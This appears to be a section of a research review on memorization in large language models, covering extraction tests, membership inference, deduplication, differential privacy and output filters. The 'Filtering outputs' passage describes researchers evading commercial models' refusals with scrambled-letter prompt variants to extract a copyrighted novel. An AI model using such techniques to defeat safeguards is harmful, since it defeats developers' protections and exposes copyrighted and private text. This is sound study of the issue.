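Álvarez Lucendo's TU Delft master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), develops this account and collects earlier evidence for it. Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorize nouns and numbers faster than other words, perhaps because they help distinguish passages. Stoehr and colleagues found that recall in the smallest GPT-Neo model often depended on a few rare prompt tokens, which one attention head mostly handled. Morris and colleagues found that their models disproportionately memorized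 sequences with rare words. The most distinctive of 260,000 sequences, a string of Japanese words, ranked third for memorization, and the model could recite all of it from a single token.

Speicher and colleagues tested how much of a prompt a model needs to recall a memorized string. They trained models on a random string of 1,024 letters, then gave them prompts that kept only the letters just before each position and replaced everything earlier with other random letters. Late in training on a 26-letter alphabet, fewer than 50 to 100 of the original letters were enough for nearly perfect recall, though this was still more than the two or three given by the formula for unique contexts. The more thoroughly the model had memorized the string, the fewer letters it needed. Recall fell sharply when the earlier text was removed or filled with one repeated letter, so the model also used the rest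 of the prompt to recognize what kind of string it was reading.

Álvarez Lucendo's cleanest experiment varied the prompt's length and vocabulary while keeping its information constant. It used 2,000 sequences, each with a random 240-bit prompt and a random 50-token continuation. One version had 120-token prompts from a vocabulary of 4, and another had 24-token prompts from a vocabulary of 1,024. The model memorized the 24-token version fastest and the 120-token version slowest. With a vocabulary of 4, about 500 sequences share the same token at any given position, while with 1,024 only about two do, so a single token almost identifies the sequence. The short prompts could also be easier to learn from simply because they are shorter, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

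Other experiments in the thesis vary the rule that links the prompt to the continuation. In the easiest data, the previous token and the position determine the next token. In harder versions, the model must also use a prompt token at a fixed place, or at a place that changes from one position to the next. Models memorized the easier data first, and they took longer when they had to combine two or three prompt tokens than when they needed only one. The extra training time may partly reflect the larger amount of information in the harder rules. With a vocabulary of 100, the easiest rule is a table of at most 5,000 entries, and the others can need many times as many.

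The account explains results on real text less well. Álvarez Lucendo compared Wikipedia passages with and without a unique token at a fixed place, and models memorized both at nearly the same rate. Translating the prompts and adding identifiers also made no clear difference. Ordinary text may already contain so many cues that one more doesn't matter, or the account may not apply to ordinary text.

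Two other results suggest that identification isn't the full explanation. Huang, Yang and Potts found that models usually memorized shuffled passages less well than the originals, although shuffling creates rare combinations of tokens that should be easy to identify. When Speicher and colleagues changed a random string so that short stretches of it better predicted the next letter, models didn't memorize it noticeably faster. It is likely that identification determines how easily a model can find a stored passage, and that the model's general knowledge of language determines how much it has to store.

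### Is predictable text easier to memorize?

Researchers disagree about whether models memorize low-entropy (more predictable) or high-entropy text more easily. Speicher and colleagues found that high-entropy text was easier. Their models memorized strings from a 26-letter alphabet sooner than strings from two- or four-letter alphabets, which the Pythia model failed to memorize in 100 passes. Lower-entropy strings were also harder to memorize when they kept all 26 letters but made "a" more common.

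Studies of natural text mostly find that models recall low-entropy passages more easily. Duan and colleagues found that models reproduced more compressible passages more accurately and after fewer repeats. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect this: a model is less likely to reproduce a particular continuation when many different ones follow similar prompts.

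In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped training passages by how many edits separated the model's output from the true continuation. They pooled each group's passages and calculated the entropy of the token frequencies. Groups with fewer edits had lower entropy. The correlation was above 0.9 in several model families, compared with about 0.6 for individual passages. Group size could explain part of this, because models recite few passages accurately and a small pool contains fewer distinct tokens. When the team measured the pools with zlib compression instead, the relationship nearly disappeared in the model they show.

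The training stages that Speicher and colleagues observed explain much of the disagreement. A model first learns which letters a string contains and guesses among them, so it gets about half the letters right in strings drawn from a two-letter alphabet, but only 4% in strings drawn from 26 letters. Then it starts to memorize the letter at each position, and its accuracy on high-entropy strings overtakes its accuracy on the others. Studies of natural text often count passages that a model has seen only a few times, so good guesses account for more of the matches.

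Speicher and colleagues argue that their result rules out compression as an account of how models store strings, since the less compressible strings were easier to memorize. That conclusion is too strong, because even the string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet holds only about 4,800 bits, a tiny fraction of what a model with a billion parameters can store. Compression theory predicts which text a model will store when capacity is limited, and a single string takes up too little capacity to test that prediction.

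In one experiment, Álvarez Lucendo found that a model trained on Wikipedia passages and random sequences memorized the Wikipedia text first when the random tokens came from a vocabulary of 10, but the random sequences first when the vocabulary was 10,000. This fits the identification account, because with the larger vocabulary each random token identifies its sequence.

How much a model appears to memorize also depends on the measure. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a high-entropy language with a low-entropy one at the point where the model has learned each best. A test that counts a string as memorized if the model's recall passes a fixed threshold classed no high-entropy strings as memorized and almost all low-entropy ones. A counterfactual measure, which compares the model with one that never trained on the string,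 classed nearly all high-entropy strings as memorized and a sizeable share of the low-entropy ones.

### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, tested whether a base model's predictions reveal which passages it will easily memorize. If they do, a developer could identify risky passages before training on them. They fine-tuned models once on a million sequences of 128 tokens and counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They left out sequences that the base model could already complete.

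They then trained a classifier to predict which sequences the base model had memorized, using measurements of that model. These included how improbable a sequence was under the model, how much this varied between tokens, and how far the model's loss fell after one training step on that sequence alone. The classifier also used each sequence's compressibility, measured with zlib. The scores below, for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, give the chance that the classifier ranks a sequence the model memorized above one it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

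| Fine-tuning data | Share memorized | Score from compressibility alone | Score from all measurements | Memorized sequences found in the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.62 | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.60 | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.74 | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| Code | 2.56% | 0.63 | 0.944 | 32.8% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 0.78 | 0.900 | 7.2% |

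Compressibility alone is a poor predictor of memorization, so a text's entropy is a much weaker guide to its risk than the model's response to it. The last column comes from a separate set of one million sequences. Its low figure for code is better than it looks, because if a model memorizes 2.56% of the sequences, a list of 1% of the sequences can contain at most 39% of the memorized ones. Removing the riskiest sequences before fine-tuning substantially reduced memorization and barely affected the model's usefulness.

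Slack and Al Moubayed's early-stopping signal is available only after a developer starts training the model. Borkar and colleagues' classifier can be used before training starts, but it needs labelled examples from one earlier fine-tuning run, which can use different data or a different model family. The hardest sequences to predict were those that surprised the base model and whose loss fell slowly.

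Borkar and colleagues also found that in Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of memorized sequences followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the dataset. Each doubling of size multiplies the share by between 1.3 and 1.8, whereas in GPT-Neo, where the relationship is log-linear, each doubling adds a fixed number of percentage points. The experiments differ too much to show which formula is better, because Carlini and colleagues tested heavily repeated text from original training, while Borkar and colleagues counted new memorization after a single pass. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, since the share can't exceed 100%. The classifier's score stayed above 0.8 at every size but fell in the two largest models, so its predictions were less reliable where memorization was most common.

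## When a verbatim match is evidence of memorization

Most measurements of recall count exact matches, but a model can produce a match without having memorized the passage. The wording may be easy to predict, the prompt may contain it, or it may follow a pattern the model can continue, such as a list of numbers.

Cooper and colleagues show that a model can reproduce text verbatim by copying it from the prompt. They gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles and told it to repeat them. It exactly copied 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 openings from articles dated after its training data ended. An experimenter who tested only the training articles could mistake this copying for recall.

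A prompt can also give away the answer less openly. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a sentence as memorized if some prompt shorter than the sentence makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of this method on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt contained several words of the remark. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did, because it can also find a short prompt for a sentence that wasn't in the training data.

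### The matched comparison

A match is evidence of memorization if the model produces the training passage more readily than similar text it has never seen. Researchers have often run such comparisons as informal checks, and Cooper and colleagues turn them into a statistical test with four steps:

1. Choose the controls. These are passages with the same source, format and length as the passages under test, except that the model can't have seen them.
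2. Score every passage. The usual score is the probability that the model generates the passage exactly when given the text before it. A program can calculate this from the next-token probabilities without sampling.
3. Set the threshold. The researcher chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α in advance, multiplies it by N + 1, where N is the number of controls, and rounds down to get a whole number K. The threshold is the K-th highest control score.
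4. Claim memorization only for passages that score above the threshold.

The same test gives each passage a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 19 controls, and their three highest scores are 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁴. A training passage with a score of 10⁻⁶ scores higher than all 19, so its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A passage with a score of 10⁻¹² scores lower than two controls, so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. At a false-positive rate of 5%, K is 1 and the threshold is 10⁻⁹, so only the first passage counts as memorized. Without the controls, its probability of one in a million might look too low to be evidence of memorization.

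The test works because an unseen passage would be one more draw from the same pool as the controls. With 19 controls, its score would be equally likely to land at any of the 20 ranks, so it would rank first one time in twenty. The false-positive rate therefore can't be below 5% with 19 controls, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so a researcher who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims of memorization. The guarantee also depends on the controls. If they are harder to predict than the test passages for some reason other than memorization, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag too many passages. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. A score below the threshold never shows that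 a passage is not memorized, because another prompt or decoding method might make the model reproduce it.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

OLMo 2's developers published its training data, which makes it a good subject for the test. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of the training data in December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the base model with 50 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding produced exactly the next 10 or the next 50 tokens.

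| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the number of controls the model reproduced, plus one, divided by 5,001. At 10 tokens, the model completed 91 control passages it had never seen, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent recitation, though the test doesn't show which matches those are. At 50 tokens, it completed only one control, which turned out to contain older text from the training data, so the true floor is lower than the calculated one.

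Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a passage, whereas probabilities let a researcher choose the false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability of 0.95 to count as memorized. A 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089, because a model almost never gives a noticeable probability to unseen text of that length. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the team found memorization in 1.06% of the 10-token passages and 2.64% of the 50-token ones. The longer test found more memorization even though the model reproduced far fewer long passages.

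These figures are probably too low, because 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cut-off. When the team removed those 12, the memorization rate at the strictest possible setting rose from 0.44% to 3.06%.

### Why researchers ask for 50 tokens

By convention, a match must be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 English words, to count as extraction. This threshold may come from estimates like those of the counting models, in which a typical context becomes unique at 10 to 22 tokens in 15 trillion tokens of training text. A 50-token match is two to five times the length needed to identify a typical passage. A 10-token match is at the bottom of the 10-to-22-token range, and the same words may well occur in several documents.

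The extra length is useful because false claims of memorization come from text more predictable than average. At 2 bits per token, a typical 10-token run has a probability of about one in a million, yet OLMo 2 reproduced 91 of 5,000 unseen runs exactly. Those runs were probably stock phrases, or names and dates that the prompt made easy to guess. At three tokens, the false-positive floor was about 22%.

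No fixed match length is reliable evidence of memorization for every kind of text. GPT-2, for example, completed 50-token number sequences from the Pile, although it was not trained on that dataset. Fifty tokens is a sensible minimum for ordinary prose, but controls are needed to show whether it is long enough for tables, licences or code. With suitable controls, shorter matches can support a claim of memorization, though the standard of evidence will be very high.

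### Completing text that was removed from training

Extracting a passage from a model doesn't appear to prove that the model was trained on it. In *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* (2025), Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues trained a model, removed the training text that it could complete, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model could still complete some of the removed passages.

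Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of the passages remained in the data. A model that trained on a copy with different punctuation has in effect seen the passage. They therefore count a passage as unseen only if the training data contain no text of the same length within a chosen number of edits of it. By that definition, reciting a passage is memorization if a near-duplicate remained in the data.

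The two sides disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Ken Ziyu Liu's team also traced completions to near-duplicates and shorter overlaps, and concluded that checking for shared runs of n tokens is a poor way to decide whether a text was in the training data. Both accounts imply that deleting the exact copies of a passage may not stop a model from reproducing it. The stricter definition also has a weakness, because someone has to choose how many edits a text can have and still count as the same.

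Cooper and colleagues raise the same objection to Morris and colleagues, whose models completed unseen sequences as often as training sequences once the training set was large. Morris and colleagues had removed exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, so some of their unseen sequences may have had close copies in the training data. Near-duplicates can't explain every case, because a model that has learned to multiply can print the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without a copy of the answer in its training data. The matched comparison handles this case if the controls include similar calculations, because the model will also score well on those and the threshold will rise.

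### Memorized books and extractable books

Testing one particular book requires a different design because there is no population of books to sample. Cooper and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to score overlapping 50-token windows from four books, as they did for *The Da Vinci Code*. The threshold for each book was the highest score of any window in a newer, unseen book by the same author. Overlapping windows are not independent, so this threshold does not come with a false-positive rate.

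New books often quote older ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. The team removed such quotations from the controls before setting the thresholds, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

| Book | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
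| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

Only one window passed in the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*. All four books were in the training data, so a model does not necessarily memorize a book it was trained on. Most of the memorized text in the other three is far above the threshold (last column), so a slightly poor match between the books would not change the result much.

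The gap between the 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model memorized and the 12.3% that a person could extract word for word within 100,000 tries comes from the difference between two thresholds. The chance of seeing a passage at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the probability of generating it on one try. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, so 100,000 tries are enough only if p is at least 0.00003. The memorization threshold for this book is 10⁻²¹. Spread over 50 tokens, a probability of 10⁻²¹ means that the model gives each correct token about 0.38 on (geometric) average, while 0.00003 requires about 0.81. For more than half of the novel, the model's predictions are too good for a book it had not seen, but not good enough to recite.

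Allowing small errors narrows the gap slightly. The share extractable within 100,000 tries rises to 18.7% if a passage may differ from the original by up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. At the memorization threshold, the near-verbatim figure is only 51.5%, which is lower than the verbatim figure even though every exact copy is also a near-copy. This is because the program misses text with a very low probability and adds up only the near-copies it finds, so its total is a lower bound.

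The extractable share also depends on the decoding method, since a search for probable continuations can find some passages that sampling would almost never produce. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and some procedure can generate it with a realistic amount of computation.

Some books are much easier to extract than others. Researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to generate the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, nearly word for word in one continuous run. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the same novel from four commercial models. They recovered 95.8% of it nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Coincidence can't explain the first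 three results. But the experimental settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank how much of the book each has memorized, and the 4.0% doesn't show that GPT-4.1 hasn't memorized it.

### The dispute over five-word matches

In 2026, researchers disputed how long a match must be to count as evidence of memorization. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

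The percentages come from a measure they call book memorization coverage. They divided each book into excerpts, mostly of 300 to 500 words, and had each model write 100 versions of every excerpt from a summary of that excerpt. They compared every version with the entire book and marked each word of the book that fell within a shared run of at least five words. Before counting, they removed any five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt. Coverage is the share of the book's words that matched at least one version.

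In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the long runs as extraction but argues that the coverage figures are invalid. Cooper, who also led the work on matched comparisons, holds to the 50-token minimum. Five words are about seven tokens. For a book of 100,000 tokens, the formula for unique contexts gives a length of four to eight tokens, so a seven-token match is about as long as a run that could occur in the book by chance.

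Generating more text makes chance matches more likely. A hundred versions of each excerpt add up to about 100 times the length of the book, and one match covers every place where the phrase occurs. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no version contained more than 20 consecutive words from its excerpt.

Cooper also argues that the summaries can leak the text. Each is about half as long as its excerpt and follows the same order, often with the same names and phrases. In Cooper's invented example, a book contains "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could reconstruct the book's exact words from these details, and the measure would count all eight words as memorized. Removing five-word overlaps would not help, because the summary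 never has five of those words in a row.

To show how much these problems matter, a control would have to use books the models had never seen. Liu and colleagues instead varied the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on synthetic stories produced lower coverage than models fine-tuned on real novels, which the team took as evidence that real novels reactivate what the models had stored in earlier training. Cooper suggests that real novels might simply make a model better at turning a summary into literary prose. Even after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, GPT-4o covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before any fine-tuning, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% coverage counts as almost no extraction in a control, the same figure elsewhere can't be evidence that a model memorized a fifth of a book.

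A later version of the study breaks coverage down by the length of the longest run that contains each matched word.

| Fine-tuning data | Average coverage | 5–9 words | 10–19 words | 20–49 words | 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haruki Murakami's books, tested on other authors | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Other books by the same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

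Liu and colleagues use the table to argue that the coverage doesn't come from short generic matches. For most books, the table suggests that it does, because more than three quarters of the matched words are in runs of under ten words. Runs of 50 words or more cover only a few per cent of an average book, but for GPT-4o they cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. These runs are well above the 50-token minimum, and neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain them.

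The team also estimated how much coverage chance alone produces. Two unrelated books shared runs covering 0.9% of the text on average. When they compared a book with the versions a model had written for an unrelated book, the figure rose to 11.1%. This is well below the averages of 35.2% and 48.5%, so chance overlap explains only part of the coverage. But the model wrote those versions without a summary of the compared book's plot, so this control can't measure leakage.

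To test for leakage, Liu and colleagues checked whether excerpts with more revealing summaries had longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, four measures of overlap between summary and excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match (all between −0.09 and 0.09). This is good evidence that leakage does not produce the long matches, though Cooper never claimed that it did. Because the test used only the longest match for each excerpt, it provides little evidence about the short matches that make up most of the coverage.

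The study therefore gives strong evidence that the models have memorized large parts of a few popular books, but it doesn't establish that they have memorized 85–90% of any book. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models' training cutoff. The results would show how much of the remaining coverage comes from chance and leakage.

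## What follows for privacy and for attributing output to its sources

A language model can reveal private information about a person without repeating any text about them. If a hospital trained a model on the records of its cancer patients, anyone who could show that a particular record was in the training data would learn that its subject had cancer. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given passage was in its training data. It requires much less memorization than extraction, which recovers the training text itself. Morris and colleagues found membership inference easier than extraction in every comparison they made on text. For some models, membership inference scored 0.97 out of 1 even though greedy decoding extracted nothing.

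### A law for the average passage

Morris and colleagues used the simplest attack, which guesses that a passage was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a cut-off. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that really were training passages with the share of training passages that the attack flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The results for models of different sizes lay close to one curve:

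F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (x − 33.14)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and x is the size of the training data divided by the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues print the inverse ratio, capacity divided by data. With their constants, the printed ratio would give a near-perfect score on an infinite dataset, where they expect 0.5. Their dataset sizes match the corrected formula if x is the number of uncompressed bits of training text per parameter, counting 15.6 bits per token.

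To test the curve, they chose dataset sizes that should produce particular scores, then trained models on them.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 171 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.56 billion | 77 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 19 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
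| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The predictions are accurate at both ends of the curve and least accurate in the middle, where the curve is steepest and the smaller model was off by nine points.

If each sequence had 64 tokens, as in the team's other experiments on text, the largest dataset in the table contains about 7 tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has 1,875 tokens per parameter, and the formula gives it a score indistinguishable from 0.5. So this attack poses little risk to a person whose blog post is one page among billions. But the attack is weak, and the formula describes only the average passage.

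### Stronger attacks and less typical passages

A loss cut-off doesn't distinguish passages the model has stored from passages that are easy to predict. Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models, which are similar models whose training data the attacker knows. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them to run the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). Each reference model trains on a random half of a collection of text. The attacker records the loss on a passage in the models trained on it and in those that weren't, then checks which group's losses are closer to the target model's.

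The stronger attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a training passage above one the model never saw. On six models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained in a single pass on 20 tokens per parameter, its AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. For that much data, the law predicts an F1 score of 0.50 for the simple cut-off attack. F1 and AUC are different measures, but chance is 0.5 on both, so the stronger attack picks up a signal that the simple one misses. It works better when a model sees its data repeatedly. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through a full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it.

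An AUC above chance still doesn't let anyone identify individual training documents. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the official data in its original order apart from a small number of inserted documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. The institute's own model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as a closer reference than any real attacker could get.

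Inserting a document into the training data once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, on average, than those of a paired document that was left out. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. The attack had an AUC of 0.767, but at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 0.2% of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged at that threshold would be false alarms. Attacks with no reference model performed close to chance.

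Repetition quickly raises the share of texts the attack detects. At the same false-positive rate, it detected 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each rests on only about 100 pairs. The detection rate also depends on the kind of text. When each kind had its own threshold, the attack detected 52% of posts from the question site StackExchange after one exposure, against about 5% of arXiv papers.

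Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted templated biographies, with birthdays, universities and email addresses, into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, an attacker who knew the rest of it could use the larger model to pick a missing detail from a list of candidates almost every time. Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker knew only the name. The model also leaked information indirectly: after training on chats repeated 64 times under made-up usernames, it could match a description of a person's character to the right one of ten usernames 34% of the time.

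Fine-tuning carries a higher risk because developers often train on a small dataset for several passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) summarizes studies that consistently found fine-tuned models far more vulnerable than models trained on web-scale data. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA loses most of its apparent advantage against models that developers have protected from overfitting, and that its precision drops further when training records are realistically rare among the candidates.

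A successful membership inference attack also does not mean that the model will reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The risk that someone can detect a person's record in the training data is therefore different from the risk that the model will print it, and testing for one is of little use in judging the other.

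### Deduplication

Removing repeated passages from the training data reduces memorization because each copy adds to it. Banaei and colleagues found that the gain in log-probability was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies, rising from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.73 for 32 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data.

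Most tools, however, look for exact repeats, often of 50 tokens or more, and a model can learn a passage from copies that differ. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on books into which they had inserted 100-token sequences, ten versions of each. A membership attack had an AUC of 0.90 when the ten versions were identical and 0.87 when four tokens differed in each, compared with 0.59 for a sequence inserted only once. Spacing the four changes evenly was enough to keep the versions from sharing a run of 50 tokens. In the Pile, almost 30% of repeated sequences also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that, in later work by the same group, near-duplicates with a tenth of their text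 altered kept 60 to 80% of the effect of exact copies.

Personal data is especially hard to deduplicate, because the same name or address turns up in different sentences. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned in stages on data with no exact duplicates of the email addresses being tracked. The model still memorized 177 of them at later stages. After text that overlapped with the names in those addresses was removed and the model was retrained, it memorized only 10 of them. Wei and colleagues found that a model could still supply personal details after training on differently worded versions of a biography. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way recalled details from a name alone better than one trained on exact copies. Deduplication also does not protect a record that appears only once.

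### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any single record can do to the finished model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definition. A randomized training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S) + δ

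A small ε means that training would have produced much the same range of models without any one record. Later processing of the model can't weaken this guarantee, which also limits how well any membership attack can work. If an attack flags 1% of the records that weren't in the training data, it can flag at most e^ε × 1% + δ of those that were, or about 7.4% when ε = 2 and δ is tiny.

Developers usually obtain a differential privacy guarantee during training, by limiting the size of the update that any one example can cause and adding random noise to the total for each batch. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model VaultGemma this way from the start, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models, with ε at most 2 and δ about 10⁻¹⁰. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests on about a million training samples, using 50-token prompts, detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma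 model showed some.

The 7.4% ceiling is higher than the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues found in a model trained without this protection. But the guarantee is valuable because it holds for every record, including the most exposed ones, and for attacks nobody has invented yet. Its strength depends heavily on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a repeated sequence counts as several records. The sampling could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies, the standard rule for groups of records multiplies ε by seven, to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the formal limit no longer restricts anything. Someone whose address appears on many different pages has equally little formal protection. Differential privacy therefore works best on deduplicated data.

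Private training reduces performance mostly on factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The Google team estimates that today's private models are about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used an automatic checker to measure the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's, and 39.1% of GPT-2's, although GPT-2's training data predated all the articles. They also trained small models on invented facts. Without privacy noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned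 facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. That threshold can't apply to every private model, since VaultGemma, with a stricter ε, clearly learned some facts. It trained on far larger batches, which reduce the effect of the noise. Still, the long-tail theorems of learning theory would lead one to expect private training to reduce accuracy. If accuracy on rare material requires storing examples seen once, a procedure that prevents such storage must lose some of that accuracy.

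### Filtering outputs

Filters and refusals change what a user sees but not the model's weights. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract the first Harry Potter novel from commercial systems that had both safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the novel when simply told to. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers sent versions of the instruction with scrambled letters, capitals and word order until one worked, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the end of the first chapter.

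Safeguards therefore made extraction considerably harder in one system and hardly any harder in two others. The experiment can't show how much of this effect came from output filters rather than from training the model to refuse. It also concerned famous novels, and while a developer can compare output with a list of known books, nobody has a list of every private fact in a web corpus. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without any filter.

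Training after the main stage doesn't remove the traces either. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full official procedure that turns OLMo 2 into a chatbot, and 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained. More pretraining does reduce the effect, and documents inserted in the first sixth of the pretraining run kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. Wei and colleagues accordingly recommend placing sensitive text early in training and diluting it with more data. Both steps take little effort or money, but neither is guaranteed to work.

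### Looking up the source

If a model's developer publishes the training data, the obvious way to find an output's source is to search that data. Infini-gram's index can locate every occurrence of a phrase in trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, extends this to whole answers from the institute's open models. Within seconds, it finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also occur in the training data, keeps those made up of the rarest words and shows the documents that contain them.

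When the output is a long copy, such a search shows almost conclusively where the wording occurs, but it can't identify which copy the model learned from. The opening sentence of the first Harry Potter novel is presumably on thousands of web pages, and a search would list them alongside the book. The search also can't show that the model needed the document, since Pythia could complete the list of medical abbreviations before encountering that list in training.

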